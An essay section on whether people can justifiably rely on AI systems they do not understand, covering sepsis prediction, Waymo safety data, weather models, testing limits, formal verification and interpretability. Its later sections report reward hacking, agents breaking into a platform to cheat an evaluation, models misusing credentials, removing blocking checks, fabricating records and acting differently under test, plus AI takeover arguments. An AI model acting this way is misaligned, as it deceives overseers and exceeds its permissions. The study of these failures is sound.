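Hospitals don't always wait for this kind of evidence. Hundreds of them in the United States used a secret formula from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, despite raising an alarm for 18% of all patients. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues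 found this without needing to see the formula, by comparing its warnings with what happened to the patients. Hospitals could have done the same before they turned it on.

### Cars without drivers

Holm predicted in 2019 that self-driving cars would eventually be safer than human drivers. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Nobody can fully explain how its software drives, though the software combines neural networks with parts that people designed, and a car can contact remote staff for help in a confusing situation.

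The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at the company, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Of the eleven types of crash it examines, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over that distance on surface streets in the same areas. Its percentages imply these totals:

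| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends heavily on how it estimates their crash rate. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. This is reasonable, but it makes a big difference in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, used the whole metropolitan area, made no adjustment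 for unreported crashes and arrived at 1.27.

The institute's study is valuable because Waymo didn't run it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. On this basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

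This method may make the cars look safer than they are, because the companies write the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test to such descriptions. In 46% of the crashes for which the company's form named a police agency, the model judged the crash too minor to report and the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues may have overlooked some crashes for the same reason. But a company's wording doesn't affect whether airbags open, so Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes suggests that its advantage doesn't come mainly from careful wording.

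Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang, who included other companies' cars, found that someone was hurt in 28% of crashes for driverless cars and 66% for human-driven cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having nobody in the car to injure is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean the software drives better.

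Some outcomes are still too rare to measure. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found, cars driving as far as Waymo's would be in about six fatal crashes. A difference of two or three could be chance, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference, which would take hundreds of millions of miles. Crashes with cyclists were also too rare. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than three times as high.

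The results are also specific to Waymo. Most other companies don't publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' driverless programs later shut down. Even if Waymo's cars have an excellent record, another company's equally opaque cars could be dangerous.

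### What the network saw in the retina

Holm's third use for black boxes was to inspire research. Her example was a Google network that distinguished men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97, and researchers have since explained some of what it might be using.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network to recognize a person's sex from photographs of the retina and made heat maps of its answers. They used the maps as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations. They came up with 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes, such as the total length of the blood vessels, and measured each one in a new set of photographs. Nine appeared there, and five of those appeared again in a third set. In men, the visible blood vessels were longer, had more branches and junctions, and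 covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

The researchers taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors guessed a patient's sex no better than chance, but afterward they did markedly better. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had also improved, but in this study the researchers could say what the doctors had learned.

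The explanation is incomplete. Delavari's network learned from far fewer images and was much less accurate than Google's, which probably relied on other signs as well. A list of differences also doesn't explain why men's and women's retinas develop differently. Still, the case supports Holm's idea that a black box can start an inquiry, and it is a reason not to assume that people will never understand what a network has found.

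### Hurricanes and broken records

Weather forecasters can test a black-box model several times a day. A conventional forecast starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere and uses physics equations to calculate what happens next. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one snapshot tends to follow another. Google DeepMind also trained its hurricane model on records of nearly 5,000 storms, and the US National Hurricane Center began using it in 2025.

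A preliminary analysis of the model's first season by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, found that its predictions of a storm's position five days ahead were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. DeepMind's model also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, which people write after looking at many models.

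In 2026 it did so again. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, as of September 6, the model's five-day predictions of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the official ones, and its predictions of their strength were about as good. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and the extra day can decide whether a city has time to evacuate.

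Two seasons are still a small sample. The Atlantic has about 14 named storms in a typical year, and successive forecasts for the same storm often share the same error, so hundreds of forecasts contain less independent evidence than it seems. But the official forecasts were a demanding standard, because the forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions and their own were still less accurate.

Storms unlike any in the training data are a harder test. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed every hurricane of category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and then tested it on category 5 storms, the strongest kind. It consistently predicted much weaker storms. A city that trusted such a forecast would underprepare. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one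 ocean basin, however, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

Real weather records show a similar weakness in AI models. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied places where heat, cold or wind exceeded anything in the models' training data. The AI models often did better than the leading European physics-based model in ordinary conditions, but the physics-based model was more accurate on record-breaking events. The AI models tended to predict temperatures too close to the old record, and for heat, their error grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Physics-based models have weaknesses too, but their basic equations still hold at temperatures no one has measured.

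These experiments used older AI models than DeepMind's hurricane model, which may do better. In October 2025, the model forecast that Melissa, then still a tropical storm, could reach category 5. Melissa later struck Jamaica as one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record. But the training data contained other category 5 storms, so this forecast doesn't show how the model would handle a storm unlike any in that data.

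Forecasters haven't had to choose between AI and physics-based models, and they would be unwise to. AI models usually start from an estimate of current conditions that physics-based software has assembled from millions of observations, and most of their training data came from such software too. If forecasters run both kinds and the two disagree about an approaching heat wave, they know that at least one forecast is wrong.

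### Does reliability justify trust?

Some philosophers hold that a good record is enough to justify belief. Durán and Formanek (2018) call their version *computational reliabilism* in *Grounds for Trust*. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For instance, people can be justified in believing they see a friend without knowing how their brains recognize the face. On this account, a person can also be justified in believing a computer's output if the method behind it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the computation.

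Someone still has to find out whether the method is reliable, and Durán and Formanek suggest four kinds of evidence. Programmers can check that the code does what they intended and that its results match observations. They can test whether the results hold when the assumptions change slightly. They can look at the past successes and failures of similar methods, and they can ask experts whether the results fit what is already known.

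Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medicine. They argue that demanding transparency doesn't remove the need for trust, because a program that explains a black box is another algorithm that somebody has to trust. They add that a reliable system may justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis, but the doctor must still decide what to do about it, which depends partly on what the patient wants.

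An old objection to Goldman's theory, which the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed in 1998, also applies to computational reliabilism. The process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and it may be reliable under one description but not another. A Waymo car turning left in the rain is an example of Waymo's driving in general, of the latest version of its software, and of that version's left turns in the rain. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are good evidence about its driving in general, but they include many older versions of the software, and the newest version may have a very short record of left turns in the rain. Computational reliabilism doesn't determine which description matters.

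Engineers can partly answer this by testing the version and conditions in question, as London recommends. But to decide which differences matter, they need some idea of what the system responds to. Rain might affect its cameras, while the color of the passenger's coat surely won't. So judging reliability usually relies on some understanding, even if only a rough idea of what could go wrong.

The four kinds of evidence also fit simulations better than neural networks. A programmer can check a climate simulation's code against the equations it is supposed to solve, but there are no such equations for most of the numbers in a trained network. People therefore have to judge many AI systems mostly by tests and their track record. DeepMind's record is strong evidence of how well its model will forecast next week's hurricane, but weaker evidence if that hurricane is stronger than any in the training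 data.

### Looking for harm

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, thinks that looking inside algorithms is mostly a distraction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to see more than a system's inputs and outputs. O'Neil replies in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, that an auditor's job is to find out whether a system is hurting people, while the engineers' job is to work out why and fix it. She sees a conflict of interest if the same people do both.

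She collects all the historical data she can get and examines how the system treated actual people. She calls understanding a "misleading and unattainable goal", and says that even the programmers don't really understand their algorithms. She also doesn't mind if a system's reasoning is flawed, as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

One of her examples is a program from the company Optum that helped US hospitals decide which patients should get extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. It calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

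The comparison exposed the harm without anyone examining the model's inner workings, as O'Neil says. But the researchers could explain the harm because they knew the program's designers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. From this they could also see how to fix the problem. So her division of labor works as long as the engineers who have to fix a problem can learn more than the auditors did.

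Her approach has a more serious limit, which she partly accepts. Historical data show harm only after it has happened, and only to people the system has already dealt with. A commenter on her post worried that a system might pass every test and still have an underlying fault that later caused a catastrophe. O'Neil answered that this is always a risk, even for people who think they understand a system, and that all anyone can do is keep monitoring it. That is a reasonable answer for a program that scores patients every day, because monitoring can catch a fault after it has harmed some people but before it harms many more, though it would help little if the first failure were catastrophic.

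### Why experience could settle so much

People in these fields could learn from experience because similar cases kept recurring. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, Swedish radiologists read hundreds of thousands of mammograms, and even a quiet hurricane season produces many forecasts. Feedback also usually comes quickly. Everyone knows within five days where a hurricane went, and a crash is obvious at once. Feedback on mammography is slower. Counting interval cancers takes two years and counting deaths takes much longer, so the evidence is weakest on deaths, which screening is meant to prevent.

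People can also accept a system that makes mistakes if it makes fewer than the alternative. A missed tumor can kill the patient, but radiologists miss tumors too, and a program that misses fewer will save lives overall. The same reasoning applies to car crashes and weather forecasts.

This record supports premise 3, that people can be justified in relying on what they don't understand, but it offers little support for the idea that they have no choice. Two radiologists could go on reading every mammogram, people can still drive, and the physics-based weather models are still running. The studies also needed these alternatives as a comparison to judge how well the black boxes performed.

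The argument that some mistakes are tolerable assumes that they happen separately. When one human driver looks away from the road, other drivers don't all look away too. But thousands of Waymo cars can receive the same faulty update, and every hospital that uses a particular program will have the same blind spot. So a low average error rate in the past doesn't rule out many failures at once.

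## When an unexplained solution cannot be verified before use

Waymo built its safety record by running a taxi service. Nobody can do that with a system whose first failure would be a catastrophe, such as software that flies an airliner. People have to know such a system is safe before they use it, and if nobody can explain how it works, they have to find out by testing.

### How much testing is enough

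Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So *n* trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the limit is about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials only about one time in 20.

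Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Showing that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

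A larger fleet would finish the test sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones points out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that size would probably consist of customers' cars, so people would already be using them during the test. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, notes that the calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly speaking, a company that updated its software every month would have to restart the test after each update.

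Aviation has a much stricter target, which is that a failure that could bring down an airliner should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft and roughly 30 years for all the world's airliners together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

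Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that we can scientifically claim only relatively modest reliability for software. For example, if someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they can claim only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing.

Engineers can extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed, but they would still have to find the remaining ones. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program from an earlier experiment, which failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs. But the last bugs almost never cause failures, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. This figure matches the earlier one only by coincidence.

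Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult. Neural networks trained on similar data are likely to share weaknesses too. And as Butler and Finelli point out, proving that failures are independent enough for an aircraft would take as much testing as proving the program's reliability directly.

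Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to Butler and Finelli's target takes about 1.3 years. Simulation can speed up other tests, but it can't test for hazards that the simulator leaves out.

People also rarely rely on test results alone. An examiner may license a new driver after half an hour on the road because people know from centuries of experience what others can see, what they fear and how they make mistakes. Engineers know flight software through its design. Aviation standards require them to trace the code to written requirements and, for the most critical software, to show that their tests exercise every decision in it. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of neural network, and a trained network has no lines of code that correspond to requirements in this way.

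### What more testing would not fix

Even a large number of tests can mislead if they don't match the conditions of use. In 2018 John Zech, Eric Oermann and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but only 0.82 at a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the first two hospitals than at the other, and networks could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, so recognizing the hospital was a useful shortcut. More X-rays from those two hospitals would only have confirmed the higher score, just as more tests at room temperature would not have revealed that Thompson's evolved circuit depended on that temperature.

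Readable code can suffer from distribution shift too. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed much faster, so one number became too large for the space reserved for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into flight. But within weeks, investigators could trace the failure to a single conversion between number formats. The engineers could have found the error before launch by checking the code against the new trajectory.

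Some decisions allow only one attempt. After its launch in December 2021, the James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself too far from Earth for astronauts to repair it, and NASA counted 344 points at which a single failure could have ended the mission. The telescope unfolded successfully. The engineers couldn't rehearse the whole sequence in space, but they understood the parts well enough to test them separately on the ground and calculate how they would behave together. If a search program had produced the design and nobody knew what each part did, the engineers would have had much less idea what to test.

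A system can also pass every test and still do the wrong thing, because people often can't state exactly what they want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

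AI developers call this *reward hacking*. Anyone watching the boat could see the mistake, but newer systems are harder to monitor. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help when the system is optimizing for the test.

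A very strong system may still have weaknesses that almost never come up by chance. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Human amateurs can beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy is to let KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the program's stones, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

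The researchers then tested three defenses, and in 2024 reported that none reliably stopped the attacks. KataGo's developers had added positions of this kind to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat the updated version 91% of the time. The researchers also trained a version against one attacker after another, and a new attacker beat the result 81% of the time. Finally, they built a program with a different kind of network, and an attacker still won 78% of the games against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, a weakness people could describe in a sentence but still didn't understand well enough to remove.

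KataGo's millions of ordinary games had shown almost no sign of the problem. The 3/n rule holds only if future cases arise in the same way as the tests, which isn't the case when an opponent looks for weak points. Developers can look for weak points themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

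OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test a model in every situation, and that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Test results can therefore look better or worse than the model's behavior in real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Theoretical work also shows that testing alone can't rule out behavior that someone has deliberately hidden in a network.

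### Advice from a more capable system

AI safety researchers have debated the hardest case, in which people would have to judge a plan from an AI far more capable than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that such an AI could kill everyone, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if a plan were powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, people couldn't check it before carrying it out. The plan would have to rely on things people don't know, or they could have made it themselves, so they couldn't use their own knowledge to work out everything it would do.

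Yudkowsky has compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the Middle Ages. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody had discovered. But they could switch it on and feel the air. His argument therefore depends on people being unable to try the plan out. He acknowledges this when he writes that nothing he describes would be impossible for scientists who had 100 years and unlimited retries. He expects that scientists will instead have to succeed on the "first critical try".

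Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, agrees with part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, perhaps without clear warning. But he considers Yudkowsky's claim about checking overconfident and probably wrong. He argues that in practically every area of research and development, it is much easier to recognize a good solution than to come up with one.

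John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). If checking were generally easy, people could delegate almost anything, because they could pay only for good work. But he expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, he would find a flaw that he had never thought to look for and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

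People would put far more effort into checking a plan that affected everyone than into checking a keyboard, but effort is of limited use if nobody knows where to look. An AI trained to win people's approval is under much the same pressure as the manufacturers. Training tends to remove the faults that evaluators notice and leave the ones that are hard to see.

Even if Christiano is right that checking is easier than producing, checking could still be too hard to keep people safe. For some tasks, checking is the harder of the two. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A cautious user can get by without such a method by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop, but this means rejecting some good programs. The disagreement about AI advice is therefore partly about whether people could accept the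 losses from rejecting every plan they can't check, especially if they thought a rival would act on one.

Recent attempts to check AI-produced research, or to use AI to check research, give each side some support. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, but medicine and materials science have nothing comparable, according to Hindustan Times. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough for a correction or retraction, and asked AI models to find them. The best model found 21%, and only about 6% of the problems it reported were on the list. Models have improved greatly since then, but a reviewer still can't know how many errors everyone has missed.

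Seeing how the work was done helps people check it. Also in 2025, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah examined two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it, looking for faults such as choosing which results to report after seeing how they turned out. These faults are often not visible in the finished paper, and the researchers could detect them much more reliably when they also had the code and logs.

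In April 2026 Anthropic researchers had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model with answers from a weaker one, a problem on which a program could score their ideas. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance otherwise lost to the weaker model's mistakes. The agents recovered 97%. But some of them tried to cheat, for example by running code to read off the answer they were supposed to predict. Their best method also made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on one of Anthropic's production models. Scoring the ideas was easy, as Christiano would expect, but a high score didn't guarantee that an idea would work elsewhere.

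### Proofs about neural networks

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. Many neural networks consist of units that add up their inputs and then replace any negative total with zero. For example, a tiny network might have one input, *x*, and two such units. The first unit's total is *x*, the second's is *x* − 1, and the network's output is the first unit's result minus the second's. The specification might be that the output must never be more than 1.

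Each unit is "on" if its total is positive; otherwise it is "off" and its result is zero. If *x* is zero or less, both units are off and the output is 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, only the unit that computes *x* is on, so the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, both are on and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. These three cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the network meets its specification.

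Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. A verifier has to skip most of them, much as the Pythagorean triples program skipped colorings. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used this approach to check an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that warns drones of possible collisions. Researchers had replaced its two-gigabyte table of instructions with 45 networks of 300 units each, which needed less than three megabytes. Katz's team proved, for example, that the networks they checked would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. They also found a case where one network broke a different safety rule.

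Newer verifiers calculate upper and lower limits for each unit's value and check separate cases only where the limits are too loose. They can handle much larger networks, but usually for narrower claims. An annual competition for verifiers has included an image network with 138 million adjustable numbers, while the largest language models have trillions. A proof about an image network normally shows only that its answer for one particular picture will stay the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount, not that the answer is right.

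Networks that are easy to verify have been much less accurate. By 2024 the best such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, classified about 54% of the unaltered photographs correctly. For about 35% of the photographs, verifiers could prove that the network would still give the correct answer if each pixel changed by up to 3% of its range. Ordinary networks classify more than 99% correctly, but without any guarantee.

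In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard also showed that the rounding errors in computer arithmetic can make a network violate a property that a verifier has supposedly proved. The greater problem is writing the specification. Engineers could write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, or harmful advice in terms of words, so in those cases a verifier has nothing exact to prove.

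### A simple backup

Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying a black box by verifying a system that can override it. For example, a neural network might steer a warehouse robot at up to 2 meters per second. The brakes slow the robot by 2 meters per second every second, so it needs 1 meter to stop from top speed, plus 0.2 meters for the tenth of a second the brakes take to respond. A short program can apply the brakes whenever an obstacle in the robot's path comes within 1.2 meters, plus a margin for measurement errors. Engineers can then prove that the robot will never hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does.

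The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea in the 1990s and gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its flight computers had sophisticated new control software and could fall back on simpler software based on the older 747. American F-16 fighters have a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, regardless of why the pilot is flying at the ground. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of them unconscious.

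A backup works only if it can detect danger in time and has a safe action to take. The warehouse robot's guarantee fails if its sensor misses a glass door, and if that sensor relies on a neural network, the safety system itself contains a black box. Even stopping isn't always safe. In the 2023 Cruise accident, the car stopped but misjudged the collision. It then pulled over toward the side of the road, as its designers had planned for a crash, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. For an unexplained diagnosis or economic plan, there may be no equivalent of braking.

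### Reading the network itself

*Interpretability* research tries more directly to find out what a network is calculating. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how hopes for it have risen and fallen. Researchers first looked for neurons, a network's basic units, that each stood for a single concept, but gave up. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, one of which seemed to represent God. By 2025 these had disappointed them too. Different teams produced different maps of the same model. A combination thought to mean "God" might also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

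In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on specific problems instead. They wrote that most existing techniques struggled with large models doing long, complicated tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team has come to a similar view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defense. Lindsey says the company needs them because developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models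 write down, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do the translation. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into numbers. The closer these are to the original numbers, the higher the reward. Since the text is all that passes between the two copies, it has to carry information about the numbers.

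Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that on 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model believed it was being tested. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it believed this. The descriptions also indicated this belief about 4% of the time in ordinary use, so a result just above 5% means little. The method was more useful for tracing the model's occasional, unexplained answers in Russian to faulty training data.

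The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. That seems wise, because people easily accept fluent explanations. The descriptions can point investigators to a problem, but there may also be problems that the descriptions don't mention.

Other researchers are more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had given up on single neurons too soon. He thinks a neuron in an old image network, famous for responding to both cats and cars, simply detects a V shape that both can have. *I Can See Everything* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his estimate that about 90% of neuron signals in one mid-sized language model have one main function and that researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4%. Mowshowitz considers the work important but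 thinks some of the reaction was overblown. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on those companies' unpublished designs.

Even if Cammarata is right, labeling neurons is only a start, because nobody has readable code to compare the neurons with, as engineers do for the gates on a chip. In *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball writes that interpretability is very far from solved. He compares neural networks to steam engines, which people used long before they understood the physics. Many boilers exploded in that time, so the precedent is mixed.

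*Search versus design* suggests avoiding the problem by automating design, so that a machine would produce each part with a simple, accurate account of it. AI systems that write software along with proofs that it is correct already do some of this, but only where someone has written an exact specification.

### What European law requires

European Union law requires evidence and oversight more than understanding. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. Developers must manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, keep records, and make sure people can oversee and stop the system. The system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly, but nobody has to be able to follow its calculations.

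Under the Act, most of these duties were originally to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must search for dangerous behavior and report serious incidents.

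Aviation is mostly outside the Act and has stricter rules. Manufacturers of large aircraft must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as the one-in-a-billion target. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning, limited to AI that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that its training data cover those conditions, and provide explanations suited to its users and to those who investigate its failures. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work.
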